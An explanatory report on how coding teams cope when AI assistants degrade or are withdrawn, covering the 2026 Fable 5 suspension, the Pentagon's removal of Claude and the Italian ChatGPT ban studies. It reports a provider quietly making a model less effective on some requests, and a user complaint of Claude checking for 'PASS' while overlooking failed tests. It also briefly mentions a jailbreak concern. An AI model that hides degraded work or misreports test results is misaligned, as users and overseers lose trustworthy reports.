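In June 2026 Anthropic limited a model without telling the people affected. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed to a passage in the technical document for Fable 5. It stated that Anthropic had made Claude less effective on requests about building advanced AI models, and that users would not see this. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make them visible. Few ordinary software teams would have met these limits, but they showed that a provider can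 deliberately lower the quality of some answers while the service looks normal.

### How a team can test for a decline

A team can check for a decline by giving its assistant the same tasks at regular intervals. Past bug fixes make good tasks. The team restores the code to its state before the fix, asks the assistant to fix the bug, and runs tests that the assistant hasn't seen. The team keeps the prompts, the effort setting and the agent software the same each time, and records which model answered.

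It should also pin the model by requesting one dated version instead of whichever version the provider currently offers under a general name. The date also helps with diagnosis. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, checked the logs, and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" where a newer model should have been.

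Pinning can't prevent every decline. All three faults of August 2025 occurred in the systems around the models, so a team that had pinned Sonnet 4 would still have had them. Holding the agent software at an old version isn't always wise either, because a team that did so in early April 2026 could have kept the memory bug after Anthropic fixed it. A team can help locate a fault by running the tasks both through its usual coding tool and directly through the API with its own simple program. In the spring of 2026, it should have seen results from Claude Code fall while those from the API held steady, which would have pointed to the agent software. Some tasks also need to resemble real working days. A set that always started fresh sessions would have missed the memory bug, which appeared only after an hour's break.

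Small declines take a surprisingly large number of tasks to detect. If the success rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed in each of two independent samples, one before and one after, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is about 1,090 tasks in each sample. For a fall from 80% to 60%, it is only about 80. If the 3% drop from Anthropic's brevity instruction meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a team would have needed about 2,940 tasks before the change and another 2,940 during the four days it lasted to detect it.

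Using the same tasks both times can greatly reduce the number of runs a test needs, because the two samples no longer differ in difficulty. Suppose that 7.5% of tasks passed before and fail now, while 2.5% failed before and pass now. The success rate has again fallen by five points, but a test designed for paired results needs only about 310 tasks, each run once before and once after. If 20% of tasks change their result and the drop is still five points, it needs about 630. If the results of the two runs are no more alike than those of unrelated samples, reusing the tasks doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

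Running 109 tasks ten times each reduces the effect of chance, which helps show whether the assistant has changed on those tasks. But it reveals little about the rest of the team's work, and is no substitute for running 1,090 different tasks. To judge the assistant on that wider work, the team should average the runs of each task and then compare the averages. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three a year even if the assistant had not declined, so a team should rerun the test after a bad result before acting on it.

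Everyday records can supplement the test tasks. A team can track how often AI-written changes fail their tests on the first attempt, or how often the agent reads a file before editing it, as Laurenzo did. These records cover far more work than a test set could, but they can also change because the work got harder.

### Why a few good or bad sessions prove little

Suppose a developer gives an assistant ten tasks one week and ten the next, and its true success rate falls from 80% to 75% in between. The assistant still has about a 50% chance of doing at least as well in the second week. In September 2026, some users called Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.1 a step backwards while others defended it (The AI Downside, *‘Absolutely Horrendous’*, 2026), and both groups could have been describing their own sessions accurately. The same was true in August 2025, when the routing fault gave some Claude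 Code users a run of bad answers but did not affect about 70% of Claude Code users.

A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason to run the test tasks early. Willison observes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, but Anthropic's users were right twice while the company's tests showed nothing wrong. Specific complaints are the most useful. One user in The AI Downside's collection described Claude running a set of tests, searching the results for the word "PASS" and overlooking the tests that had failed, and a team can turn that complaint into a test task the same afternoon.

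## Who can take an assistant away, and what happened when they did?

Providers, governments and employers have all withdrawn AI assistants from people who were using them. The two best-documented cases involve the US government and Anthropic. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer in one evening. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had given itself about six months to remove Claude from its systems, but finished late.

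### Two models gone in an evening

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only to a limited group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, with extra safeguards.

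Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order under the rules that restrict which technology foreigners may receive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. They were already off when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the news shortly after midnight.

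Programs that called Fable 5 began to receive 404 ("not found") errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, so developers could still log in and use one of them in Claude Code.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood the technique to amount to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which is close to what many teams ask a coding agent to do every day. The company also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

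Officials took the matter more seriously. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites press reports that Amazon had flagged the technique, that the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and that the company had ninety minutes to respond. Some of the officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

Access came back in stages. In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

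In return for the lifting of restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department explicitly reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic does not meet these commitments or circumstances change, so a team that went back to Fable 5 in July was using a model that could be restricted again.

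### What customers did

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many teams switched to an older Claude model, moved to another provider or stopped work. The disruption was probably modest for most teams, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have built much around it. A team that had spent a year adapting its tools and habits to one model would have had far more to rework.

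The devtake article recommended that developers switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and name the chosen model explicitly, so that their software wouldn't send requests to an unexpected and perhaps more expensive substitute. It also recommended keeping another company's model tested and ready. Willison (2026) called the news "nuts", which seems to have been a common view among developers.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who used AI. Companies did not need to do this in June because Anthropic shut off access for everyone. But if a provider could verify nationality, a similar order could cut off a Canadian developer while an American teammate kept access. The team would then have to divide its work by nationality or stop using the model.

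The order surprised executives in Europe. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of Accenture, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of losing access seriously. He advised companies to reduce their most critical dependencies while alternatives matured, since few European models could compete with the American ones. Arno Schäfer, chief executive of the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, which stands to gain from such concerns, said that customers now treated losing access as a business continuity issue.

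It isn't clear that many customers acted on this concern. Birchall cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market. In the same research, 43% said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty when they decided where to run it. Warner thought most executives he spoke to would still put cost and performance first.

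### A kill switch, or the wrong legal tool?

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off technology that other countries depend on. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that it disproved claims that the US government would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a French conservative, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight.

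The order's wording gave them some grounds for this. It applied based on people's nationality, regardless of how they used the models, so it covered a French engineer protecting a hospital's computers but not an American criminal.

Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, made that criticism himself but rejects the kill-switch reading. He thinks the government was responding to a security concern, whether real or exaggerated, and used the only legal tool immediately available. Officials had reportedly asked for a withdrawal that covered Americans too, and seemed content when Anthropic switched the models off everywhere. A government that wanted to cut off Europe would have had no reason to take the models from its own citizens.

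On this account, the nationality rule came from the law that officials used. Export controls treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they provide no obvious power to stop an American from using an American model at home. In the 1990s, the government used similar powers to restrict exports of strong encryption but left domestic use alone.

Christakis reviews the other laws that officials might have used. The main emergency-powers law for economic measures requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and its exemption for informational materials could protect a text-generating service. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to recalling a product. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)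 can recall some of the products it regulates.

This is the more convincing explanation of the original order. It fits the staged return of Mythos 5 less well, because the customers who got the model back early were American companies and agencies, and any foreign customers had to wait. Foreign users were therefore worse off for part of the period, though that doesn't prove the government set out to hurt them.

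Kahn reports that some people in the industry suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February. Others blamed Anthropic for advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

If the order was a kill switch, teams outside the United States have the most to fear and American teams have little to worry about. If it was a security measure imposed under a law poorly suited to it, American teams are exposed too, as they were in June. Choosing another American provider may not remove the risk either, since OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request.

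### Six months to leave the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

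The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. A little over an hour before that deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon.

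Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. On 5 March a Pentagon memorandum gave departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies had no such period. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies. The Treasury removed them within a week. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, which was disabling Claude, received instructions on 2 March to find out what depended on it and what might replace it. Ideally, a company would know both before losing the service. The National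 Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

The uncertainty spread to private companies. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep serving a contract with the FDA. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been ended and their workflows disrupted, and that members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's help.

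Franklin Turner of the law firm McCarter & English predicted that most contractors would find it very hard to certify that Anthropic was nowhere in their supply chain, partly because people can use its products to write open-source code. Other companies may build that code into their programs without knowing how it was written. A ban of this kind can stop future work, as an outage does, and also cast doubt on code that a team finished months ago.

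### What replacing Claude involved

Changing the model may have been the quickest part. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, said that removing one model and installing another was simple. The hard part was everything people had built around the model.

Palantir's Maven, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and identify targets, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. A prompt that produces a well-organised summary from one model may produce a poor one from another, so someone has to retest each workflow and often rewrite it.

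The replacement also had to pass security reviews before it could run on classified systems. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there could take months. A defence official had admitted in February that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival models were behind in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

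People had to adjust too. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and regular users learn which answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn worried that users would keep watching for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The same could easily happen to a developer who has learned that one assistant tends to forget error handling, then switches to one that handles errors well but invents library functions.

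On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* on the Korean site iNews24, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The article attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, although the dates it gives suggest little more than one.

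Michael said military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong incentive to describe the change as a success. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the lack of agents and API access on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, so this isn't a fair test of the models either.

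Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. His reason, that any provider might fall behind its competitors, had little to do with the quarrel. In March, Fortune had quoted him describing a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how dependent they might be.

The Pentagon could set its own timetable partly because Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off there. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the military's systems. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, used the model as a service that Anthropic could end. Once the company decided to comply with the June order, customers couldn't keep the model running for another week while they prepared.

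### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled all three unlawful. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its models.

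Government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so the removal of Claude continued.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a model with too many restrictions might stop unexpectedly during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic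 PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

The two rulings reach different conclusions about the government's motives, but both can stand because they concern different laws. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and a military contractor may use it for unrelated work. The Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts.

The right to challenge the designation did little to protect customers from disruption. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that, under the law at issue in Washington, a company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to petition the court. Anthropic had that right, but a contractor that had built its product on Claude could only wait for the result. Lin's first order came 27 days after Trump's ban, and several agencies had removed the software by then. Her final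 ruling came exactly six months after the ban, when the phase-out was due to end.

### When a provider or an employer decides

Providers have also cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a company that makes a popular code editor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that it had less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Some Windsurf users could still use Claude by paying Anthropic directly and connecting their own accounts. Windsurf regained full access in July after another company, Cognition, bought it.

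Ownership can disqualify a customer too. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China and some other countries to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in those countries. A software team in Singapore could lose Claude because of who owned its parent company, even if the team's own work had not changed.

Account bans affect one customer at a time. Providers suspend accounts they believe have broken their rules, and they can suspend a legitimate team by mistake. Anthropic accepts appeals, but a team can file one only after it has lost the service. Regulators can also act against a provider. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's regulator acted against the company.

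The least disruptive withdrawals happen when providers routinely replace old models with newer ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The team usually moves to a better model from the same company, but it still has to test that its prompts and tools work as before.

An employer can withdraw an assistant that still works. Hale (2026), in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, reported in October that the two companies were trying to reduce their reliance on other firms' AI. Both develop their own AI models, so their engineers would probably have an alternative. Employers can also withdraw an assistant because of its cost, as the managers in Jellyfish's account did when they replaced Claude Code. Employees can do little except try to persuade a manager, but an employer that plans ahead can choose a convenient date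 and train people on the replacement first.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Notice | What users lost | Length | Substitute | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Practically none | Two models, for all customers | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older Claude models | None for customers; Anthropic negotiated |
| US civilian agencies, February 2026 | None, or a few days | All Anthropic products | At least until the court order of 26 March | Other providers' models | Anthropic sued and won |
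| Pentagon, March 2026 | 180 days | All Anthropic products | Still excluded in November 2026 | At first, no other model authorised for classified work | Anthropic sued, with conflicting results |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than five days | Most of its direct supply of Claude | About six weeks | Other providers' models, or users' own Claude accounts | No formal one known |
| Routine retirement by Anthropic | At least 60 days | One model | Permanent | Usually a newer Claude model | None |

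The length of notice poorly predicts how much trouble a withdrawal causes. Fable 5's customers had almost no warning but could switch to Opus 4.8 in minutes, using the same login and coding tool. The Pentagon had six months and still missed the deadline, because it had to rebuild software, approve new models and retrain people.

A software team could lose much more work from losing a whole provider than from losing one model. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 weekdays, or 96 working hours. If moving to an older Claude model cut a developer's output by 10%, the loss would have been 9.6 hours of normal work. If the order had covered every Claude model and cut output by 40%, the loss would have been 38.4 hours. Both percentages are assumptions. A team that already had another provider's model approved and tested would have lost less in the second case.

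## How do output and code quality change when the assistant is gone?

Italian developers lost access to ChatGPT during a four-week ban in the spring of 2023, and two research teams measured the effect using public records of their work on GitHub. One team found that less experienced developers did slightly more work in the first days of the ban, while the other found that beginners' output fell by about 15% over the four weeks. In the main results of both studies, experienced developers produced about as much as before.

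### The Italian ban

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April. The ban is useful to researchers because it applied to every developer in the country at once. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that people who choose to adopt an assistant may differ from others in skill or motivation, so researchers studying adoption can mistake those differences for effects of the tool.

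Italian output could also have changed that spring for other reasons, such as the approach of Easter. Both teams therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Italy:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Suppose the average Italian developer goes from ten code changes a week to eight, while the average French developer goes from ten to nine. The estimated effect of the ban is one lost change a week, because the other would probably have been lost anyway. The method works only if, without the ban, Italian output would have followed the same trend as output elsewhere.

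In April 2023, Monash University economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no clear change in Italian output overall. The first paper tracked the hourly output of about 8,000 users, whereas the new one uses daily records for 36,358 users and separates them by experience. They don't explain why the large fall disappeared, but the 50% figure is no longer reliable.

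The new paper compares GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, from Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban took hold and the week after. It records whether each user produced anything visible on GitHub each day, such as a saved change to the code or a closed pull request. On an average day, about 23% did. Among less experienced users, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the ban raised that share by about two percentage points, or 8%.

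Experienced users' output hardly changed, but their chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for improvement) on a given day fell from about 2% to 1.2%. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this as a loss of productivity on more routine work. The evidence is weak because the study tested many outcomes, some of which would appear to change by chance, and the drop is not statistically significant after correcting for that. A separate comparison of people working on the same projects found that experienced users' chance of producing something on a given project and day fell by about a fifth. The ban may therefore have reduced experienced developers' output more than the main result suggests.

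### What the study counted as quality

Kreitmeir and Raschky measured quality by the share of a user's closed pull requests that were merged, reasoning that a project's owners merge changes they find acceptable and reject the rest. For less experienced users, this share rose by 1.2 percentage points after the ban, and the increase remained clearly significant after correction for multiple tests.

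It is much less clear that their code got better. The average was only 2.6%, because most users close no pull requests on most days and each of those days counts as zero. The measure can therefore rise simply because people merge something on more days. The share of days with at least one merge rose by the same 1.2 points, from almost the same starting level, so this could explain most of the gain in "quality". A merged change can also contain a bug that nobody notices for months.

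Two checks in the paper's appendix raise further doubts. In the week before the ban, the Italian merge figure had fallen by 0.7 points relative to the other countries, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal. After the ban, the average time between less experienced users' first and last recorded actions of the day also rose by about eight minutes from a base of 51, so they may have produced more because they spent more time coding.

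Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT gave beginners bad answers. They cite an experiment in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who lost such a tool might waste less time on code that wouldn't work. This is plausible for the chatbots of early 2023, although Kreitmeir and Raschky admit that ChatGPT could simply have been a distraction.

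### A longer study with the opposite result

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban over 16 weeks. They matched Italian users with similar users in France and Portugal, and counted each user's new projects, commits and pull requests per week. These contributions fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, they fell by 15.2% and may still have been below normal in the four weeks after ChatGPT came back. For everyone else, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

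| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions that week |
| Beginners | Accounts opened in 2017 or later | Newest quarter of accounts |
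| Change in beginners' output | Up about 8% | Down about 15% |
| Measure of quality | Share of closed pull requests that were merged | None |

The length of the study can't explain the conflict. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few to show the full effect, but they found an even larger fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban alone. The choice of countries probably doesn't explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results after leaving out each comparison country in turn. When they counted contributions, as Bonabi and colleagues did, less experienced users still did better.

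The definition of a beginner may explain some of the difference. About half of Kreitmeir and Raschky's users count as less experienced, including people who had been on GitHub for six years. If the ban hurt only real newcomers, a group that broad could hide the effect. The length of the baseline also matters, because one unusual week can distort a four-day baseline far more than an eight-week one. For that reason, the estimate from Bonabi and colleagues is probably the better guide to output, but it doesn't measure code quality. Settling the disagreement would require applying both methods to the same users.

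A 6.4% fall over four 40-hour weeks is about ten hours of normal work per developer. That is small compared with the gains people often report from AI assistants. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and work, found productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in workplace experiments, with generally smaller gains in natural experiments such as the Italian ban. A manager who uses a controlled trial to predict how much work an outage will lose will probably overestimate it.

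### Evasion and substitutes

The Italian studies also understate how much developers lose without the tool, because some people kept using ChatGPT. A virtual private network (VPN) could make a user in Italy appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from the other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point index on the first working day, and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

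These figures cover all Italian internet users, so they don't measure how many developers evaded the ban. Many employers also prohibit such tools on their networks. Bonabi and colleagues studied the first week separately because they assumed few people would have found a way around the ban by then, but the search data suggest that people started looking for one immediately.

Developers could also turn to other AI tools, mainly GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as they typed. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if many had switched to Copilot, output would have held up better in the programming languages it fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in projects using those languages and by 8.5% in other projects. The gap is small enough to be chance, so there is no good evidence of widespread switching, but the test can't rule out a little. The two papers disagree about whether other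 companies' chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates for both that fall after the study ended.

Some Italian developers had also never used ChatGPT and so lost nothing, but neither research team could see which developers had used it. If the ban had no effect on non-users, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 12.8% for users if half of the developers used ChatGPT, or about 26% if only a quarter did. The fall among users is the better comparison for a software team today, in which nearly everyone uses an assistant.

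### What happened when a customer-support assistant failed

Workers who have learned from an assistant may keep some of the benefit after it stops working. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs of this in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), a study of customer-support staff whose assistant suggested replies during customer conversations. When the assistant went down, the staff kept some of their gains.

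This encouraging result only partly carries over to coding. Support staff deal with similar problems many times a week. They read the suggested answer, send it, and see whether the customer is satisfied, so they can easily remember what worked. A developer who asks an assistant to explain an error message might learn the same way and recognise it next time. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix the error, and sees only that the tests pass, has much less to remember.

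del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make a related distinction. They warn that some gains in experiments on simple tasks may come from people submitting the AI's output unchanged, which is automation rather than learning. Gains of that kind would vanish with the assistant. For complex tasks, the studies in their review disagree about whether novices or experts benefit more, so the support study is a poor basis for predicting which developers would cope best.

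### Can people take over code that AI helped to write?

A team that loses its assistant also has to maintain the code it wrote with the assistant's help. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such code is harder for someone else to change without AI. The experiment ran from October 2024 to January 2025 and had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small recipe website written in Java. Developers who liked working with AI used it for 39 of them, and others wrote the remaining 37 without it. In the second phase, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The random assignment makes the two groups in the second phase comparable, whereas in the first phase people who preferred AI might have differed in other ways too.

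| Result of the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code health, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Individual times varied so much that, despite the 37-minute difference, the data fit anything from a saving of 90 minutes to a loss of 38. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in this phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI-assisted code of this kind is drastically harder to maintain, but it can't rule out a moderate difference.

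The times are also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks and the researchers often had to replace the recorded time with the person's own estimate. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished it. The researchers had invited about three people for each first-phase solution. Similar numbers finished with each kind of code, so there is no sign that AI-assisted code made more people give up.

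The code-health score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and lowers a file's rating for patterns known to make code harder to understand. There were some differences between the groups that the average score does not show. People who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated part of it worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people who extended code written without AI. The second group more often introduced a different fault, writing functions that pass around many separate numbers and pieces of text instead of organised data.

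The tasks don't resemble taking over a large system written by agents. The website had about 2,500 lines of code, which one person can read in a day. Most of the first-phase developers who worked with AI used Copilot, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, and the researchers saw no case of an agent doing the whole task by itself. Someone usually supervised the code closely as it was written. A system with half a million lines written by agents may have parts that nobody has read carefully.

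The amount of code can be a problem even when each file is tidy. One first-phase participant, who set out to use AI as much as possible, added 10,788 lines for a single feature, while the most anyone added without AI was 660. About 90% of the 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a library for styling web pages, and the result had the second-highest code-health score of the phase. The score is an average over files, so having much more code to maintain doesn't by itself lower it. Borg and colleagues also cite He and colleagues (2026), who studied 806 GitHub projects and found that adopting Cursor led to faster development but also to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checks.

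The developers who took over the code were also unusual by today's standards, since only two of those assigned to the second phase were habitual AI users. A team that loses its assistant in 2026 would be handing AI-written code to developers who rarely code without AI, a situation the experiment barely tested. Whether such developers lose skill over months or years is a separate question.

### Unfamiliar work

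In the first phase, developers who used AI had a median time 30.7% shorter than those who didn't. If the assistant caused the whole difference, a task that takes 100 minutes with it would take about 144 minutes without it. But the groups were not randomly assigned, and the group without AI included more advanced Java programmers, so the assistant's true effect could be larger or smaller.

Participants' comments suggest that much of the extra time went on unfamiliar tools. Many were experienced in other languages but new to Java or to the framework behind the website. One .NET developer working without AI described reading "one StackOverflow page after another". Borg and colleagues received 25 comments about trouble setting up the project on a developer's own computer, only one of them from someone who had used an assistant.

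The Italian data are consistent with this. Bonabi and colleagues counted how often developers used a programming language that was new to them. During the ban, this fell by 8.4% overall, a result of borderline statistical significance, and by 15.2% among users with moderate experience. Among those users, the fall was concentrated in web, specialised and low-level systems languages. There was no clear fall for general-purpose languages such as Python and Java, which have plentiful manuals and tutorials. These comparisons are based on small numbers, so the pattern is more believable than the exact percentages.

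This would help explain why the same outage can barely slow one developer and stop another. Someone fixing a familiar part of the online shop knows where to look for the bug. A colleague who has relied on an agent to work in an unfamiliar part may have to learn the language and then the code before looking for it.

### Why agents may be harder to lose than chatbots

In 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, struggled to recruit developers willing to work without AI. This is good evidence that developers prefer to have it, but weak evidence that they can't manage without it. A developer can turn down a study with little consequence, but could lose their job for refusing to repair a broken checkout page because the assistant is down. Many who would decline the study would probably do the repair.

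This difficulty makes experiments less reliable. Developers who agree to give up AI are likely to be those who depend on it least, so a study of volunteers may underestimate how much an ordinary team would lose. Borg and colleagues had less difficulty in late 2024, when about a quarter of the people who signed up had never programmed with an assistant. Even so, one participant used AI after being told to work without it. Another, who normally relied on it, followed the instructions and came away doubting that it was as valuable as expected.

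The Italian results are even harder to apply to a team that uses agents. A developer in early 2023 typed a question into a chatbot, read the answer and copied the useful parts into the code. If the chatbot disappeared, the developer lost a source of advice but still had the code open and knew what to do next. Agents now write much of the code themselves, so if one stops halfway through a change to 20 files, its user has to work out which parts are finished.

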